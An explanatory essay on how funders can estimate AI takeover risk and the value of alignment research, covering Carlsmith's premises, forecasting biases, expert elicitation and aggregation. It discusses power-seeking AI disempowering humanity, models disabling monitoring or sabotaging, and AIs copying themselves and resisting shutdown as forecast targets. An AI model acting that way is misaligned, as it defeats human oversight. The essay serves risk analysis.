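To judge how far a piece of research lowers the risk of a takeover, an expert has to consider when dangerous systems might arrive, whether companies would release them and whether people could stop one that misbehaved. Decomposition means estimating each of these separately and then combining the answers. If a disaster requires A, B and C all to happen, then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

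Each factor after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The breakdown helps a funder because she may have some idea of how her money affects one step, even if she has no idea how it affects the overall chance of success.

### Six premises

The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or hacking. They also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

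Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters to estimate the same premises. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong measured record in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith published their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
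|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
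| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system that people built out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives.

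In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), found no revised probabilities for the individual premises. Expecting AI sooner can't explain the increase by itself, because even if premise 1 were certain, multiplying it by the original probabilities of the other premises would give only 7.9%. Carlsmith must also have become more worried about at least one later premise, or about disasters outside the argument.

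The first five premises give a 5.4% chance of disempowerment by 2070. If alignment success means avoiding that outcome, its chance is 94.6%, but 35 percentage points of that come from futures in which nobody can build the systems. If people can build them, the chance of success is 91.7%.

The superforecasters are more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, including the one on alignment. Multiplying the probabilities of those three premises gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. Multiplying the last three gives 0.5% and 25%. The superforecasters apparently expect alignment to be hard but think people will cope anyway.

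Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' view. He didn't find their written arguments very persuasive, and he wasn't sure how far to trust them on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He also regards premise 6 as largely a matter of ethics. His answer to that premise alone makes his final figure 2.4 times as high as it would be with theirs.

### What an alignment budget could change

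Carlsmith doesn't discuss which interventions would lower the risk, so funders have to work out which premises their money affects. Alignment research bears most directly on premise 3, since it could make safe systems easier to build. Better tests before release would make premise 4 less likely, and better monitoring, or trustworthy AI systems that help contain the others, would do the same for premise 5. Alignment funding would have little effect on premises 1 and 2 unless the research happened to make AI more capable or showed that less agentic systems could do the same jobs.

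Cutting the probability of any premise by some fraction cuts the product by the same fraction. If research halved the probability of premise 3, Carlsmith's risk estimate would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%, and the superforecasters' from 0.2% to 0.1%. Someone who accepts his numbers would therefore value that research about 25 times as highly as someone who accepts theirs, even though both agree that it halves the probability of premise 3. A programme that cut the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5 by a quarter each would lower Carlsmith's estimate to 2.2%.

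These calculations assume that the other premises stay the same, which is often wrong. Research will probably solve the easier versions of the problem first, leaving cases that are worse on average. As an invented example, suppose the 40% in premise 3 consists of two equally likely cases. Systems that seek power disempower humanity 10% of the time in the milder case and 42% of the time in the severe one. The average is 26%, which matches Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 together. If research eliminates the milder case, premise 3 halves to 20%, but the 26% rises to 42%. The overall risk then falls from 5.1% to 4.1%, a reduction of about a fifth, instead of the half expected if the other premises stayed the same. A funder who changes one premise should therefore re-estimate every premise after it.

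### Whether long chains push estimates down

Breaking a forecast into steps and multiplying their probabilities can mislead. People are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the product. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named this the "multiple-stage fallacy".

| Probability given to each of six steps | Product |
|---|---|
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
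| 95% | 74% |

Few people could explain why they gave a step 90% rather than 80%, yet making that choice for all six steps in a forecast roughly doubles the overall probability. The number of steps can also change the result. If a forecaster gives one step 80% and then splits it into two equally likely steps, each should get about 89% to keep the product at 80%. Giving both 80% would lower the product to 64% without any new evidence.

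People may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. By premise 5, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite every effort to prevent it. That should make anyone less confident that people can contain them, but the superforecasters still gave premise 5 only 5%. If they had said 25%, the product of their estimates for all the premises would have been 1%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related criticism of the survival model by Cappelen and colleagues, in which humanity has four layers of protection. He argues that someone with no idea how well the layers work should give a higher probability of doom than the model first suggests, because the failure of one layer may be a sign that the world is bad at protecting itself. If the first layer fails half the time, but the later ones fail 60%, 70% and 80% of the time once those before them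 have failed, the chance that all four fail is 17%, compared with 6.25% if each fails half the time.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, objected to Carlsmith's framing and thought it more natural to treat the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough for disaster. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a similar concern, that Carlsmith asks how people might avoid a catastrophe instead of how they might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Getting to 2070 unharmed doesn't achieve that. If safety requires six things to go right, and a forecaster gives each of them 80%, the chance of safety is 26% and the chance of disaster is 74%. Reluctance to assign probabilities near 100% therefore raises the estimated risk in this framing, whereas it lowers the estimate in Carlsmith's.

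One reply is to break down the good outcome as well and check whether the answers agree. Carlsmith did this in an appendix. Each row below applies only if the rows above it have failed.

| Way to avoid the catastrophe | Chance, if the others above fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build the systems at a feasible cost | 35% | 35.0 points |
| No strong incentives to build them | 20% | 13.0 points |
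| Safe systems aren't much harder to build | 60% | 31.2 points |
| No failure does $1 trillion of damage | 35% | 7.3 points |
| People contain the failures | 60% | 8.1 points |
| Disempowerment isn't a catastrophe | 5% | 0.3 points |
| Total | | 94.9% |

The total matches his 5.1% because he made the two sets of numbers consistent, and he doubts that the exercise removes much bias. A better test would be for someone who had never seen his premises to write down what has to go right. Still, the table shows that he attributes 31 points of safety to premise 3, about twice as much as to the two rows below it combined.

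Another reply is to ask for the overall probability directly and compare it with the product of the step estimates. The superforecasters' direct answer was 1%, five times their product. In a survey by Bates, the direct answer was 23% and the product was 19%. Among self-described experts in that survey, the direct answer was 39% and the product was 30%. The product was lower in all three cases, as expected if Yudkowsky's objection is right.

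Some of the superforecasters' gap could have another cause, because multiplying medians doesn't necessarily give the median product. Suppose Ann gives two steps 10% and 90%, Ben gives them 90% and 10%, and Cat gives both 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. Their own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%, and none of the three has made a mistake. Separating this effect from bias requires comparing each person's product with their own direct estimate. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their two figures differed and in which direction.

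Direct estimates aren't necessarily better than step-by-step ones. Carlsmith points out that a forecast with few premises can hide how many things must go wrong, and some disasters do require many conditions. If the two methods give very different numbers, the forecaster has a reason to recheck the steps, but not yet a reason to prefer either number.

### Distributions instead of single numbers

Bates argues that the problem is using a single number for each step, because people's uncertainty about some steps spans a factor of ten or more. He borrowed his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have seen no sign of aliens. He wrote his essay for a contest on AI forecasts run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker.

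He asked 42 people interested in AI risk for probabilities on six steps similar to Carlsmith's. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. His questions covered catastrophe from out-of-control AI at any date, assuming someone builds AI with general human-level abilities. He then picked one answer at random for each step and multiplied the six together, so each result could combine answers from six different people. He repeated this 5,000 times.

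Just over half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. The results skew low because a single low answer makes the whole product small, and later answers can't raise it since none can exceed 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%.

Bates's headline figure is 1.6%, compared with the 19% he got by multiplying the average answers. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds. Calculating it from 5,000 simulated risks means converting them to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability. Readers objected that this isn't the probability of a catastrophe. The ordinary average of the simulated risks, which one reader gave as 9.65%, is six times as high.

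The objection is right if the simulations represent worlds that people might really be in. If a fair coin decides between a world with a 1% risk and a world with a 50% risk, about 255 out of 1,000 such worlds would end in catastrophe, so the fair betting odds correspond to 25.5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.1%, and anyone who bet on that basis would lose money. The geometric mean is easier to justify when several people give their opinions about the same event, because it is a standard way to pool forecasts. Bates's data are partly opinions and partly simulated worlds, so both sides had reasonable arguments. He plays down the 1.6% and wants readers to look at the whole distribution.

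If the draws are independent, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the ordinary averages. Uncertainty about the steps therefore doesn't lower the ordinary average at all. (That the 9.65% is below the 19% suggests that the "averages" in his survey results weren't ordinary ones either.)

A funder also needs the ordinary average. If research cut the probability of one step by a quarter in every simulated world, it would prevent a quarter of the catastrophes. With an average risk of 9.65%, that is a reduction of 2.4 percentage points. Using 1.6% instead would give a reduction of only 0.4 points and badly undervalue the research.

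Drawing each answer separately also ignores links between a person's answers, as Bates acknowledges. Suppose a pessimist gives two steps 90% each and an optimist gives them 10% each. Multiplying each person's answers gives risks of 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random gives 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which average 25%. Half of the mixed results are 9%, a risk that neither person believes in. If people who expect alignment to be hard also expect AI to be hard to contain, as seems likely, the method understates the average risk and the share of very dangerous worlds.

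Bates recommends that funders spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, because the right strategy depends on which it is. He says it would help to know whether people could contain a misaligned AI and whether alignment will turn out to be easy.

### Finding the questions that matter

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed a way to find such questions and measure how much they matter. They applied it to the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a world population below 5,000.

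Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would shift that probability a lot, sometimes assuming an earlier event had happened. These events form the nodes of a tree that branches according to whether each one happens. The researchers turned them into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answer. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their probability of extinction if it did or didn't happen.

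The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects to change her mind. A question about an event that would transform her view has little value if the event almost certainly won't happen. The Brier score can illustrate this. If she gives extinction a 10% chance, she expects a score of 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9).

| Invented question | Chance of yes | Extinction risk after yes | Extinction risk after no | Expected Brier score | Share of maximum value |
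|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly likely, moderate shift | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.080 | 11% |
| Very unlikely, large shift | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 0.087 | 3% |

McCaslin and colleagues also report each question's value as a percentage of the maximum, which is what a forecaster would gain from learning the outcome. In this example, learning the outcome would reduce the forecaster's expected score from 0.09 to zero. They compared 13 of the interview questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms.

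| Question | Source | Percentage of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away basic rights from part of a country's population by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050, at a cost of over $5 million | Interviews | 1.59% |
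| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
| "Superalignment" succeeds | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Restrictions on computing power | Platforms | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten from the platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The best question still had only about 6% of the maximum value, so these forecasters expected to remain nearly as uncertain about extinction after learning the answer.

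Whether superalignment (aligning superhuman AI) would succeed was the most informative of the platform questions, but it still scored low. The superforecasters mostly cared about concrete harms. The experts also valued questions about harms, but gave more weight to whether anyone had aligned an advanced AI. One of their most informative questions was whether the world would still lack an aligned AI with general abilities by 2070, judged by alignment tests and surveys of experts. As summarised, that question would also resolve yes if nobody had built an AI with general abilities. A forecaster who thinks the absence of such AI would make 2070 safer has to average that case with the one in which only misaligned systems exist, so her answer is less informative about alignment than it seems.

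The difference between the groups is weak evidence because there were only eight forecasters. The experts were chosen partly because they were worried about AI, and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference might reflect their prior views rather than their expertise. Participants also had to answer difficult conditional questions very quickly.

A question can be useful for forecasting without identifying something useful to change. In a study by McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot, meaning an alarming incident short of catastrophe. These are conditional estimates, so they reflect what a warning shot would reveal about the danger as well as any effect it might have, such as frightening people into taking the risk seriously. A funder who wanted to add her budget as a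 node would need interventional estimates, meaning estimates of what would happen if she changed it.

### From chains to risk models

One belief can affect several steps at once, not just the next step in a chain. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project maps the main disagreements about advanced AI as a network of linked hypotheses, to show which beliefs affect which conclusions, so that changing one updates all the others that depend on it. In such a network, an alignment budget could affect the difficulty of building safe systems, the quality of tests and the ability to contain failures at the same time, although somebody would still have to estimate every link. Bates hoped the project would eventually replace his survey's numbers with better ones.

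In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues propose six steps based on practice in industries such as nuclear power. They have tested the steps mainly on cyberattacks.

1. Choose representative scenarios by combining attackers, targets and types of attack. Their example has 560 combinations, most of which they discard as implausible or redundant.
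2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the steps an attack must complete and the damage if it succeeds.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a standard set of hacking tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if the hardest task an AI system could reliably do were a particular one from that set.
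6. Combine the estimates by random simulation to get a range of possible damage.

Murray and colleagues note that splitting an attack into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows where a defence would help most. But a long, detailed chain leaves out routes that nobody thought of, which an expert judging the whole attack might have allowed for. Experts may also picture different routes for each step, in which case their combined estimates don't describe a coherent attack. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step once an expert can estimate it, or sooner if good data exist for the step as a whole.

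To check whether reviewers would notice bad inputs, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is reassuring, but it comes from only one person, in a field with many past incidents to compare the numbers with.

The method accounts for defences only through the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, and it could account for a budget in the same way. Suppose 100 groups each attempt two attacks a year, an attack has to complete three steps with success rates of 50%, 40% and 10%, and a successful attack causes $50 million in damage. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of success, so the expected damage is 200 × 2% × $50 million, or $200 million a year. If experts think that an extra $20 million a year for defenders would cut the last success rate from 10% to 5%,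 the expected damage falls to $100 million a year. The experts would be answering the same kind of question as in step 5 of the method, but for a level of spending instead of a level of AI capability.

Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control too, but it would suit that risk less well. There are no past incidents from which to estimate the risk without AI, and the expected number of attacks per year is of little use for a takeover that can happen only once. Alignment research might also make an AI system less inclined to attempt a takeover, whereas motives are usually fixed in models of human attackers.

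A budget could still enter the forecast through a measurable quantity, such as the share of misbehaviour that monitors catch. Suppose experts expect a larger budget to raise that share from 50% to 70%, so that the share missed falls from 50% to 30%. If Carlsmith's probability for premise 4 fell in proportion, from 65% to 39%, his overall risk estimate would drop from 5.1% to 3.1%. A funder could check within a few years whether the money had improved the monitors, but not whether the probability of premise 4 had fallen in proportion. It wouldn't have if the misbehaviour that monitors still missed was the most dangerous kind.

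## Running an elicitation and combining the answers

Response curves, interventional estimates and chains of premises all require someone to supply probabilities. Emailing a few well-known researchers is a poor way to get these probabilities, because people read questions differently, stay close to the first figure they see and defer to the most prominent person in the group. An elicitation is a structured procedure designed to limit these errors. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five such procedures for health care, including a modified Delphi method, Cooke's classical method and IDEA.

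IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the protocol in enough detail for others to run it. The guide is written for conservation scientists, who often need estimates of quantities that nobody has measured, but researchers have also tested the protocol on geopolitical questions in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency.

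Suppose a funder wants to ask a panel the earlier coin-toss question. She needs the probability of no takeover before 2045, both with the $500-million-a-year programme and without it.

### Choosing and training the panel

Hemming and colleagues recommend a group of 10 to 20 people, and note that accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12. The main requirement for including someone is that they can understand the questions. Age, experience, publications and reputation help an organiser find candidates, but they are very poor guides to who will judge well. Past accuracy on closely related questions is the best guide, but organisers rarely have data on it.

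Nobody can identify the best expert in advance, so the protocol calls for a varied panel. The funder might invite alignment researchers, machine-learning engineers with no connection to safety work, computer-security specialists, people who have managed large research programmes, and a few superforecasters. Each participant gets a codename so that nobody knows whose estimate is whose.

The panel first meets to go through the wording and to hear why the funder wants numbers instead of words like "likely". Members then answer practice questions whose answers will soon be known, on subjects such as the weather or share prices. Until the discussion stage, they may consult any source and talk to anyone except each other.

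### Two private rounds with a discussion between them

In the first round, each expert privately gives the lowest plausible value for each probability, then the highest plausible value, then a best guess. Someone who starts with a best guess tends to stay near it, whereas asking for the extremes first makes people look for evidence on both sides. Asking for "plausible" values discourages useless answers such as 0% to 100%. Hemming and colleagues also suggest holding back background material until after this round, so the funder shouldn't show the panel Greenblatt's 7% and 75% before then.

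Questions about quantities need a fourth number, which is how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the two bounds. The analyst uses it to put everyone's ranges on the same scale. With best guess B, lowest value L, highest value U, stated confidence C and target confidence S, the adjusted bounds are

lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert expects monitors to catch 65% of sabotage attempts in a future test and is 60% confident that the figure will fall between 40% and 80%. Rescaled to 80% confidence, that range becomes about 32% to 85%. Asking everyone for an 80% range would be simpler, but in earlier experiments people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level.

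The experts then see a graph of everybody's estimates, and a facilitator asks about the largest differences. In an invented example, "Heron" thinks the programme would raise the chance of success from 60% to 61%, while "Maple" thinks it would raise it from 55% to 70%. Heron had assumed that researchers outside AI companies would have no access to the most capable models, and Maple had assumed they would. The question didn't specify this, so the facilitator adds a sentence about access. In the second private round, Heron's estimated gain rises from 1 point to 4, and Maple's falls from 15 to 11. Their remaining disagreement is about what researchers could achieve. Respondents to Bensinger's survey had no such opportunity to clarify the questions, and their different readings only came out in their comments.

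The facilitator doesn't push for agreement, and outliers stay in unless they are clearly mistaken. Hemming and colleagues also want the final report to show each person's second-round estimate next to the group's.

In a standard Delphi study, experts also answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between, but they usually don't talk to each other. An expert might therefore move her answer towards the middle just because she is in a minority, without learning why the others disagree. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that adding a single discussion makes the answers more accurate.

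For quantities, IDEA usually averages the experts' lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately. This is easy to explain but can give a very misleading range. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, plot two experts estimating a percentage. One gives a 90% range of 5 to 25 with a median of 15, and the other 40 to 60 with a median of 50. Averaging the bounds gives a range of 22.5 to 42.5. If each expert's probability is spread evenly between the points they stated, neither gives more than about a 13% chance that the true value is in that range. Averaging their probability distributions instead gives a 90% range of about 6 to 59, which reflects their disagreement.

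Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that the ranges produced by the shortcut failed a standard statistical test of calibration in 18 of 33 professional studies. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge evidence of this kind but still advise averaging the bounds until somebody has tested an alternative for use with IDEA.

### Weighting experts by seed questions

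Equal weights give people who judge uncertainty badly as much influence as people who judge it well. Roger Cooke's classical method tries to tell these groups apart with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know, or will soon know, but the experts don't. Experts usually answer individually, without a second round of estimates after discussion. For each question, they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

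These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's percentiles are right, the true answers should fall into the intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Write p₁ to p₄ for these shares, s₁ to s₄ for the shares that actually occurred and M for the number of seed questions. The mismatch is

r = 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. It is calculated from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Four possible records on ten seed questions show how the score varies.

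| Answers below the 5th percentile | 5th percentile to median | Median to 95th percentile | Above the 95th percentile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The highest possible score on ten questions is 0.83, because ten answers can't split exactly 5-45-45-5 percent. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into the difference between the first two rows, since both experts may be well calibrated. The last expert is clearly overconfident, with six surprises in ten questions when only one was expected.

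A second score, for information, rewards narrow distributions. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, except that anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen threshold gets no weight. Suppose three experts have calibration scores of 0.83, 0.10 and 0.002 and information scores of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 (the information scores are invented). The products are 0.415, 0.15 and 0.005. With a threshold of 0.05, the first expert gets 73% of the weight, the second gets 27%, and the third gets nothing despite giving the narrowest distributions.

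Many real experts resemble the third one. In studies conducted before 2006, 73% of 322 experts had calibration scores below 0.05 on questions from their own fields.

Weighting experts by performance helps somewhat. For each of 33 studies, Colson and Cooke repeatedly used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them. On an index that multiplies calibration by information, the weighted combination beat equal weights in 26 of the studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. It scored higher because its distributions were about twice as informative, but its calibration on the test questions was only about three quarters as good. A funder who mainly fears overconfidence might therefore still prefer equal weights.

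Good seed questions for alignment would have to be about measurable things. Hanea and Nane sort seeds by whether they come from the subject itself or a neighbouring one, and by whether the answer already exists or will only be known in the future. The examples below are suggestions.

| Type of seed | Possible question for an alignment panel |
|---|---|
| Same subject, future answer (best) | In the next safety report from a named AI company, in what percentage of test runs will the new model try to disable its monitoring? |
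| Same subject, existing answer | In a finished but unpublished experiment, by what percentage did a new training method reduce deceptive answers? |
| Neighbouring subject, future answer | How many serious software vulnerabilities will a named company report next quarter? |
| Neighbouring subject, existing answer (last resort) | According to an unpublished audit, what percentage of a laboratory's computing power went to safety research last year? |

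Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a one-day workshop with up to 35 questions of interest. Finding 15 would be difficult for alignment, because the people best qualified to answer such questions often work at the organizations that hold the answers. An expert who had already read the answers in a safety report would seem better calibrated than they are.

A larger difficulty is that the method was designed for continuous quantities, while "no takeover before 2045" is a yes-or-no event. Cooke also proposed a version for the probabilities of events, but people have rarely used it, and it needs many more seeds. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of estimate carries over to another. The funder could reasonably use the method to weight estimates of, say, the amount of misbehaviour that monitors will catch, but using the same weights for the chance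 of a takeover would be much harder to defend.

### How the form of the question moves the answer

Careful weighting doesn't help if the question's wording shifts everyone's answer. In AI Impacts' survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median risk was 5% under one wording and 10% under another. The survey also asked about timing in two ways, and the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automated only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so most of the 69-year gap presumably comes from what the two wordings bring to mind.

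The format in which people answer can matter far more. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes one such case. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%, compared with 5% for extinction from any cause. The researchers then asked the same people again, this time giving them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities. The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause. The AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000, and so would the value of a programme that cut the risk by a given fraction.

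The second set of answers may not be better. When the institute removed the smallest reference probabilities, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything else on the list. Ordinary numbers can be just as unreliable. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%.

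Reference events sometimes help. During the conversation, Rodriguez guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies from a bee or wasp sting. Karger told her that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, and she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. But unlike deaths from stings, AI takeovers have no historical record to check estimates against. The institute hadn't yet tried the reference scale on superforecasters or experts, whose estimates of AI risk might also fall.

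Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 40% probably isn't confusing small probabilities, so this effect should matter most for sceptics. The funder could check this by giving the scale to a random half of the panel in the first round. She could also ask half the panel for the chance of success and the other half for the chance of failure. If the two halves' answers don't add up to roughly 100%, the wording may be responsible, although with 15 people a gap of several points could easily be chance.

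### Turning five estimates into one

Suppose five experts finish the second round with the estimates below. The figures are invented and give the probability of success, meaning no takeover before 2045.

| Expert | Without the programme | With the programme | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 22% | 2 |
| B | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| C | 70% | 75% | 5 |
| D | 90% | 92% | 2 |
| E | 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
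| Mean | 65.8% | 69.7% | 3.9 |
| Median | 70% | 75% | 5 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 77.7% | 83.1% | 5.4 |

For the last row, the odds without the programme are 0.25, 1, 2.33, 9 and 99. Their product is about 520, and its fifth root is 3.49, which corresponds to a probability of 77.7%. The calculation uses odds because taking the geometric mean of probabilities can give chances of success and failure that don't add up to 100%. If one expert gives success 1% and another gives it 99%, the geometric mean is about 10% for both success and failure. Using odds gives 50% for each.

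As with Bates's simulated worlds, the mean gives the fair betting odds when the experts hold rival views of how the world works and the funder thinks each view is equally likely to be right. The mean is less suitable when the experts have different evidence. Suppose three people start at 50% and each independently learns something that moves them to 80%. Anyone who knew all three facts would be at about 98%, but the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 80%. Alignment researchers mostly read the same papers, so raising their combined forecast as high as 98% would usually be a mistake.

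The median protects the result against typing errors and wild misreadings. But it would still be 70% if A had said 1% instead of 20%, and a funder worried about disaster might want A's opinion to count for more.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have weighed much the same evidence but disagree about how strong it is. It gives people near 0% or 100% a lot of influence, so it makes sense only if they have thought about the difference between 99% and 99.9%. If E said 99.9% without the programme, the combined figure would rise from 77.7% to 84.7%, while the arithmetic mean would barely move. If E said 100%, the combined figure would be 100% whatever the others thought.

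The last column of the table matters most for a decision about money, and the mean has a clear advantage there because the gain in the mean always equals the mean of the gains. The median lacks this property. It rises by 5 points here, although the median of the individual gains is only 2. The geometric mean of odds gives the largest gain, mainly because of E, who thinks the programme is nearly useless. E's forecast rises only from 99% to 99.5%, but that doubles the odds and accounts for about 40% of the rise in the combined log-odds. A funder could therefore report the median or the geometric mean as the panel's view of the risk, but should use the mean to estimate the gain from her money.

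### Why experts go on disagreeing

Averages are also less useful when a panel contains separate camps. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with postgraduate experience or publications in AI and found two clusters of opinion. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool, believe a system that misbehaves can be switched off, and think others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second see AI as potentially an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

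Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

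AGI here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The groups disagree much less about whether self-preservation will emerge than about whether people could then turn the system off.

Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. A third said the same of the alignment problem. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with these ideas. Field concludes that better explanations of the basic concepts would help.

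That may be right, but the survey can't show it. Learning about instrumental convergence might make people worried, or people who are already worried might be more likely to read about it. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through one fellowship programme, and only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied. The broad agreement in the survey is also weaker than it looks. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both.

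If unfamiliarity were the main cause of disagreement, a long exchange between informed people should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with 22 participants in April and May 2023 and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community suggested the 11 experts in the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

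| Median answers | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

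The gap in the main estimate shrank by about 5 percentage points, and many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's position well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement.

Near-term predictions explained little of the gap either. One of the best questions the participants found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and such a finding would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions should narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

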